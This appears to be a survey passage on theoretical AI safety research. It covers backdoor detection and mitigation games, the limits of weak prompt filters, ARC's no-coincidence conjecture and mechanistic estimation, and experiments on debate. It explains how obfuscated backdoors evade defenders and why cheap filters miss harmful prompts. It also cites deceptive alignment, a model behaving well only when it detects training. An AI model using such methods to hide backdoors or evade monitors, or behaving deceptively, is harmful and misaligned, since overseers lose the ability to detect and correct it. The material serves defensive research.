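The bank in the earlier example wanted to know whether its loan model contained a backdoor. As each application arrives, it could instead ask whether that application activates one. This narrower question may be easier to answer, because anyone who uses a backdoor has to submit the trigger to the bank. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule this out, since they concern an auditor who must judge the model without being given a triggered input.

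### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this question into a game played with functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. Both players know which class of functions is allowed, for example all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
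2. The trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and see its outputs on random inputs, but it never sees the other function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

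The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. To see why, suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. An attacker who knew the trigger could pick the f that outputs 1 on it, and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The two functions would differ on only two inputs in a million, and the attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f\*. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

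If the attacker has to commit to f first, a random trigger is almost never the one input on which f outputs 1. To differ from f on the trigger, f\* must then be the function that outputs 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and will be wrong in about one game in a million.

### Defence with unlimited computing power

The defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is

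max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, dε is 0.001. The proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, which is between 98.5% and 99.95% here. If f\* may differ from f on one input in a thousand, the defender can barely do better than flipping a coin.

The defence tries to predict what f would output on the suspicious input. In this example, the defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it has, and gives them to a learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. If the function is f\*, there is at most a one in five chance that the sample includes any input on which f and f\* differ. If it includes none, the labels are exactly those f would have given, so the method learns f and predicts its output on a random input with an error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this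 with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the suspicious input if the majority prediction differs from the function's output.

This argument also requires a random trigger, because a low average error rate would help little if the attacker could choose an input that the learning method gets wrong.

The upper limit of 99.95% comes from an attack that uses 1,000 inputs the class can label in any way. The attacker gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, labels them at random, and reverses the label of the trigger. When the defender receives one of these rare inputs, it can only guess the correct label, because the labels of the other inputs contain no information about it.

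For large neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters or more. With a dimension of a billion, ε would have to be one in a trillion to give the same confidence. The defender would also have to train hundreds of replacement networks for the vote. Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that may take less computation, in which the defender samples one function from the neighbourhood of the suspicious one and compares their outputs. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

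### Defence in polynomial time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can use labelled random examples to find a rule with as small an error as desired. For these classes, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence, provided ε is small enough.

The reverse is not true. A counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which outputs an independent random bit on every input. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, because its outputs follow no pattern. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f\* that is close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting every input.

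A less trivial version adds functions with one output changed, and each such function's description includes the input where the change occurs. The attacker now has legal moves, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the one in the description. The formal theorem gives everyone access to a random oracle, because random functions are too large to write down. It is still open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest logic circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

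They proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and secure program obfuscation exist. Even if f\* differs from f on only one input and the defender is given that input, no polynomial-time method does noticeably better than guessing. The VC dimension of this class is only polynomial, so a defender with unlimited time would nearly always win.

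In the proof, f is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at the trigger, which produces a new key that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the output at the trigger. The backdoored f\* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the wrong output for the trigger.

To show that the defender cannot tell f from f\*, the proof compares both with a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct output. This program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in the stored output bit, and both values of that bit look equally plausible to anyone without the original key.

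Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, although a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger. A developer investigating their own model has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may provide similar help, but the defender in the game has nothing of this kind.

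### Recognising a trigger from the computation

For decision trees, the defender does not need to use learning if all inputs are equally likely. It runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts how many different features the tree tests on the way to its answer, and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves (end points) and the defender wants 99% confidence. It should reject any input whose path tests 17 or more features. A random input has less than a one in 100,000 chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep. All such leaves together account for less than 1% of inputs, so the defender rarely rejects an ordinary input.

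The backdoored tree f\* has to use a long path for the trigger. The trees f and f\* disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both of them. If each path tested 16 features, at least one input in 2³², about four billion, would follow both. That exceeds ε if ε is one in ten billion, so the two paths must then test at least 34 features in total. Because the trigger is random, its path in f nearly always tests 16 features or fewer. Its path in f\* must then test at least 18, so the defender rejects the trigger.

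Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its output. They are interested in such defences because they study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because nobody chooses a deceptive model's trigger at random. A defence that relearns the function may also fail on such a model, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. A defence that could detect the mechanism a model uses to tell that it is in training might avoid both problems.

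Few such defences are known, and an obvious one for logical formulas does not work. It would check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that is rare for random data. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input, the trigger, yet each of its gates receives every combination at least one eighth of the time, so the check would miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare combination, so a defence might have to simplify the formula first. This work began at the Alignment Research Center, which later made the search for mechanistic explanations a wider research programme.

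### Smoothing the model's answers

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper disabling triggers without recognising them, by adding random noise to each of many copies of the input, running the model on every copy and averaging the outputs. If the backdoor relies on a small, precise change to the input, the noise masks that change.

Their theorem covers models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, a change of length r to the input moves the averaged output by at most about 3.8r/σ. This holds for every model, including one built by an attacker. More noise gives more protection but can make the answer less accurate. For an input with n features, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√n to the average error, where L is the fastest rate at which the true answer can change as the input changes. This bound assumes that inputs are spread evenly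 over some region, but the user can also test the smoothed model's accuracy directly. About 1,000 runs are enough to estimate an averaged output to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however large the model is.

The guarantee can be very weak in practice. Suppose there are 10,000 features, L is 0.001 and σ is 0.5. Smoothing then adds up to 0.1 to the error, and a change of length 0.03 can move the output by up to 0.23. Changing one yes-or-no feature is a change of length 1, for which the bound is 7.7. Two outputs can't differ by more than 2, so the theorem gives no protection against that change. But the accuracy bound may overstate the error that smoothing adds. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen and others in which similar smoothing left several ordinary networks accurate.

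The user also needs an upper limit on how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. The attacker can also make the signature backdoor survive a certain amount of noise by encoding the signature with an error-correcting code.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to defeat smoothing. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious tax returns, and the seller wants to protect one person. The seller can make the model give the wrong answer on that person's return and on every return close to it. These are such a small share of all returns that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. Every noisy copy of the return gets the same wrong answer, so averaging the answers doesn't correct it.

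### Rebuilding an answer from other inputs

They instead query the model on random inputs from the whole population, where it is mostly right, and work out the answer from its outputs. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from 1980s methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo some n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

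Goldwasser and colleagues require the corrected answer to be essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the seller supplied, so the seller gains nothing by choosing a malicious one. The answer does not have to be right on every input. The user can check the model's accuracy with a few labelled examples. The security guarantee also requires the true relationship between inputs and answers to have a known, simple form, which the user has to assume.

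One of their methods applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of n features and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the user picks two random points on a line through it. Each point, considered alone, is distributed like an ordinary input, so the model is probably accurate there. The user extrapolates linearly from the model's answers at the two points to estimate the answer at the suspicious input, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples.

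The method greatly magnifies errors because, in high dimensions, the two random points tend to be much closer to each other than to the suspicious input. The theorem requires the model to be 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the final answer needs to be. For a house-price model with 1,000 features, getting an answer within $10,000 would require the original model to be within 50 cents on most houses. If the noise in the true data is not malicious, an improved version reduces the magnification to about n^0.9, ignoring constants, and makes the answers correct on average. A version for polynomials of degree k magnifies errors by up to about (nk²)ᵏ.

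Another method produces an entire clean model. Any function of n yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of parities. The method applies when the true function is close to a Fourier-heavy one, meaning one whose nonzero weights all have at least some minimum size τ. Examples of Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few features. If the suspicious model's error is below about τ², each important parity still has a weight of at least τ/2 in that model, so an attacker can't hide any of them. The user finds these parities by querying the model, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data.

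Mitigation can be much easier than learning from scratch. For functions whose parities each involve at most log₂ n of the n features, mitigation takes polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that learning from random examples takes longer than polynomial time. Mitigation requires the suspicious model's error to be below about 1/n², ignoring constants, which is one in a million for 1,000 features.

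The two papers from 2024 give the attacker different powers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs but not the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but not the distribution or the true answers. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods only query the model, so obfuscating its code does not defeat them. But the methods work only for simple relationships, and nobody has shown that the tasks people give language models have a similar structure.

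### Mitigation without detection

A user who can obtain a reliable answer may also be able to detect an attack by comparing that answer with the model's. If an image has only one correct label and the two answers differ, something is wrong with the input or the model. This comparison does not work for essays or computer programs, because two different outputs can both be good.

Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser studied this difference in the first version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). They proved that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, but that some generative tasks can be defended by mitigation and not by detection. In their setting the trainer is honest and the attacker only supplies inputs, so the results do not directly cover backdoors.

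The October 2026 version shows that, for some generative tasks, a defence that does extra computation after it sees the input is stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. This supports using more computation on each answer to make models more robust, but the result does not show that everyday uses of language models are among those tasks. Gluch and colleagues also rely on several advanced cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

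### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers often use a small, fast model to screen the prompts sent to a larger one. A theorem from 2025 shows that, for some language models, no filter with much less computing power than the model has can catch every prompt that leads to harmful output, because the filter cannot distinguish some of these prompts from ordinary ones. A related theorem identifies a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is also infeasible.

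The theorem about prompts assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a preset amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Early candidates depend on the difficulty of factoring and would fail against a quantum computer, but newer ones rely on lattice problems. The theorem needs this assumption because the filter and the model differ only in how much computation they can do. If every long computation had a shortcut, the filter might be able to keep up with the model.

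Developers therefore cannot, in general, make a capable model safe by leaving its capabilities unchanged and adding an external filter that takes little compute. Any system that screens for harmful requests must be able to interpret every request the model can interpret. The model itself could do the screening. The model in the proof carries out harmful requests once it has interpreted them, but a model that reliably refused them would not need an external filter.

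The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, although running one could double the computation needed for each answer. It does not apply to a monitor that reads the model's internal activations either, because the monitor can use the work the model has already done to process the prompt. Developers can also review stored conversations later with more computing power, which may be enough if the harm takes time or can be reversed.

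Weak filters can still be useful. The proof constructs a special model and does not establish how often people who attack ordinary models find prompts of this kind. A filter could block 99% of actual attempts without contradicting the theorem, but its success rate on known attacks does not show how well it would block prompts designed to get past it.

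## Whether every surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation

No known kind of short certificate could always prove that a network behaves well on every input. Some researchers therefore look for a short, checkable reason why the good behaviour is not a coincidence, which would be weaker than a proof.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians confidently believe unproved statements, such as that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. It would be an outrageous coincidence if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason, though the reason doesn't have to be a proof. For instance, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder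 of 1. Mathematicians understood why long before they could prove it, and as of early 2025 the proof still assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, turns this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits. The gates of a reversible circuit lose no information, so two different inputs never give the same output. The circuits in the conjecture map 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

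To see why P is surprising, suppose a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible strings. If n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect this to happen about 1,024 times. The probability that it never happens is about e^(−1024), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. In general, the probability is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

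As n increases, this probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests using circuits with n³ gates. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and each would have P with probability about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so chance alone should not produce even one circuit with P.

Some circuits do have P, but for a reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, for example. ARC conjectures that there is always some such structure, and that a short text can point it out. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and an advice string, such that:

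1. for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice can be weaker than a proof, because V may accept some circuits that don't have P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, so the probability of P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P, and it can do so by accepting "the first n bits are unchanged" as advice, although most circuits that fit this description don't have P. This still meets the second condition, because hardly any random circuits leave their first n bits unchanged.

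ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. Many random circuits have this property anyway, and V could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs. Testing doesn't work for P because violations are too rare to find with random inputs. If n = 100, a typical random circuit has about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs that violate P, but these are only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the inputs that end in zeros.

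ARC has also looked at small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with property P. *A computational no-coincidence principle* reports that the reason a circuit had P was always obvious from looking at it. ARC doesn't know whether this remains true for large circuits.

### Its place in complexity theory

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. To show this, we take any Boolean formula and build a reversible circuit whose input consists of three blocks of n bits. The first block holds an assignment for the formula. The circuit leaves the last block unchanged if the assignment satisfies the formula, and flips all its bits otherwise. If the last block starts as all zeros, it therefore stays that way exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so the circuit has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

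If V also had to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99% of random ones, the advice strings would be certificates for a coNP-complete problem. NP would then equal coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes is false. The 99% condition is much easier to meet, because V can accept any circuit with unusual structure that might lead to P.

The conjecture may be impossible to settle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that it is true if NP equals coNP, so disproving it would also prove that NP differs from coNP and that P differs from NP. Proving it may also be impossible. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. Even without a proof, someone might still find a verifier that appears to work.

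Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to ARC. *Amplifying* also suggests that it is probably false. The paper proves that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised as close to 100% as desired, although V may then need far more time.

One commenter objected that many mathematical facts, such as a program stopping after exactly 100 steps, are true only because the computation happens to come out that way. ARC replied that such facts are unsurprising when there are many programs to choose from. If ten bits specify a program and each program has a 1% chance of showing some behaviour, about ten of the 1,024 programs will show it. The conjecture concerns only events too unlikely for this kind of selection to explain.

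### What it would mean for interpretability

ARC is interested in circuits because a trained neural network is also surprising in this sense. It predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. ARC says it might stop believing that such behaviour always has an explanation, and change its research direction, if the conjecture were false. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write that if the conjecture were false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

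The conjecture is false if every verifier that meets the second condition misses some circuits with P, even if those circuits are nothing like the networks that training produces. If the conjecture is true, explanations exist, but finding them may be infeasible, and people may not be able to read them. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be about as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and wants to give it to an algorithm that answers questions about the network's behaviour.

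Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture that is closer to practice, using wide neural networks with random weights. The network's outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, as they are for random reversible circuits. They showed that this happens in deep, wide networks exactly when the activation function (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum) is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, whose values range from −1 to 1, meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it is never negative. Two unrelated inputs already have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one ReLU layer, and in a very deep network all inputs give nearly the same output. Subtracting about 0.4 from each ReLU output fixes this.

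In their version, the network has n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs, and the surprising property is that no input makes every output negative. As stated, this property is not rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so about 37% of networks would have the property if the outputs were independent. V would have to accept all of these, which violates the 99% condition. If the property were instead that no input makes a fixed half of the outputs all negative, its probability would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)). Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their result on independence is weaker than the one for reversible circuits, where the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small.

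### The matching sampling principle

The circuit conjecture doesn't specify a use for explanations. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a practical test of whether they help predict a network's average behaviour.

Suppose a developer has a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and wants to know how often a model produces one. Running the model on random inputs and counting catastrophes takes far too long if they are rare. Suppose also that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. If the analysis is wrong and the three conditions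 always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets a "mechanistic" method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. To prevent it from just containing the answer, ARC splits the input into two parts. The method must estimate the average over the second part for random choices of the first, and the first part has too many possible values for the explanation to list every answer.

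ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits, a simple analysis of its weights predicts an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ unless there was an explanation for why other inputs should also produce 1. Such a method is useful if a model might behave well only on tested inputs.

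The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts have no explanation. A Boolean circuit might depend on only ten of its input bits and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can identify the ten bits, but the only way to find the 49% is to run the circuit on the combinations. ARC hopes a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure.

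An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the principle is that, for any training method, another algorithm can build the explanation during training and take about as long as the training itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to watch the training because obfuscation can hide a model's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights, as in the game between attacker and defender described earlier. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan, which is to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights.

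### Estimates for random networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC reported a method that beats sampling at estimating a given network's average output, for one kind of network (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks without attention, with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

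The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how the values in each layer are distributed, without running the network on any input. This is easy for a single ReLU unit. If the unit's weighted sum follows the standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate made by averaging 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

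In a whole network, the units in each layer are also correlated. The method therefore tracks cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and the first-order cumulant of the output is the estimate of its average. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

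Wu and colleagues prove that the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width n, when the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method mainly on ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer, its best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the best versions did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised the code.

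The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, their typical error was below 30%, whereas a sample of 5,695 inputs would almost always contain no such event. A developer who could make similar estimates for a trained model could train it to avoid a dangerous behaviour that had never occurred in testing.

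However, the guarantees cover only networks with random weights, and training changes the weights in ways the method would miss. High-order cumulants are small enough to ignore in a wide random network, but a trained network might contain a unit that responds when an odd number of 20 other values are positive. No smaller group of those values would predict the unit's response, so a method that tracks only groups of up to four could miss it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after every training step to identify the high-order patterns that matter, which ARC expects to be much harder.

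Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

### Whether explanations can be found

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. He questioned the no-coincidence principle itself. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for why it should be true.

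Matolcsi's main objection was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appear together in its training data, which is due to American history. An explanation of the model has to accept such facts without explaining them. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it will not reveal a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to accept.

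He also worried that a search that rewards deeper explanations might run out of time before it reaches the parts of a model that matter for safety. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The search might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use. He knew of no method that would direct the search to the right questions.

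ARC replied in 2026 that its plan had changed. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. An explanation should capture all the structure the model has learned, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions matter. The estimator deals with unstructured details by using more computation. ARC wants to accept without explanation only the simplest facts that account for the data. That would allow the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

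This more ambitious goal answers part of the objection. An explanation of a chess program would have to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. Real data remain a problem because every language model learns from them. ARC's *Mike's-Eye View* argues that it is safe to learn about the world from samples, since nothing has optimised the world to deceive us, whereas training may have optimised a model to do so. But it says that ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

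In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates whether explanations exist from how hard they are to find. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of this kind. ARC also bets that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that gradient descent could be used to explain what gradient descent has learned. Christiano considers this second bet much riskier and puts its chance at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, whereas Matolcsi had put the chance at roughly zero.

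There is little evidence so far about trained networks. ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC cannot yet explain them by its own standard, and Christiano writes that doing so would be a huge milestone.

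## Experiments on debate with people and language models

The debate theorems assume a judge who settles the last small step correctly and an honest debater who finds the winning reply. Experiments can test whether people and trained models behave this way. Most experiments hide information from the judge, whereas the theorems limit the judge's computing power, and the results depend heavily on this difference.

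### Debates about hidden evidence

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one, and they take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has six. The judge, a small classifier like the one later used in the rewinding experiment, picks whichever of the two digits fits those pixels better.

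Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In debates, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates. Lies worked best when the false digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

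The debaters searched thousands of continuations before each move, so the experiment tests whether honesty wins when both sides play well. It doesn't test whether a judge can follow an argument, and the debaters had no way to lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" as the debaters' advantage over the judge.

Random pixels are also a weak comparison. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats the experiment with a single adviser, who names a digit and chooses all the evidence. The judge sees four of the image's 36 squares. When the judge had trained only on random squares, a strong adviser could exploit its mistakes, and debate was 5 to 23 percentage points more accurate than the single adviser on six sets of images. But averaging the judge's outputs over random squares worked almost as well as debate.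 Debate's advantage over the single adviser disappeared once the judge had trained on evidence the players chose. On handwritten digits, judges that knew the claimed digit were right 94.4% of the time with a single adviser and at most 94.1% with debate. The opponent seems mainly to have protected a judge that hadn't trained on such evidence from manipulation.

Experiments with people used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues let judges read the story briefly and gave them one or two rounds of argument, and found no significant benefit from debate. Julian Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), hid the story from the judges. Debaters could quote from it, and the judge could question them and decide when to end the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74%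 of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the different result to longer debates, the judge's questions and the larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. They also made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge found most convincing, and judges became more accurate. This result supports the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when debaters can quote a text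 that settles the question.

The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that debate was partly helping judges find evidence rather than check reasoning. A judge who has never seen a story cannot work out what happened in it by thinking longer. The judge in the PSPACE theorem, by contrast, has the whole question but not enough time to work out the answer.

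Arguments should matter more to the second kind of judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* points out that a judge with unlimited computing power could work out for itself every argument about the evidence in front of it. The theory of debate query complexity, which counts the bits a judge reads, matches the hidden-passage experiments more closely. But in that theory the judge can look at any part of the question, while a QuALITY judge sees only what the debaters quote.

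### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without hidden information in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Their tasks included mathematics, programming and logic. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* reports that, in one set of their results, debate was slightly better than a single adviser, but only one of four judges was more accurate with debate than unaided. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. A replication on mathematics problems gave similar results.

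A comparison with a single adviser can make debate look better than it is. If the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right only half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that one early model judge agreed with the adviser about 90% of the time. A follow-up led by Samuel Arnesen used a better calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate. Judges still became more accurate as debaters improved, and no single-adviser method showed a significant gain of this kind. But the judges in this study could not see the story either.

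Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden information and the assigned positions. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. For comparison, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. They scored how well the judge recognised right and wrong solutions, giving both equal weight.

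Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, and had no measurable effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critics in these pairs were better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis about why the critic helped only some pairs, since they had only five.

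These judges lack skill rather than evidence, which is closer to the theorem's setting. But the critic is allowed to agree, so the two sides are not playing a zero-sum game, as the theorem assumes. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that the method was closer to a grader with extra help than to debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The experiment tests whether judges can use a critique, but not whether honesty is still the best strategy when debaters compete.

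*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome belief bias in judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

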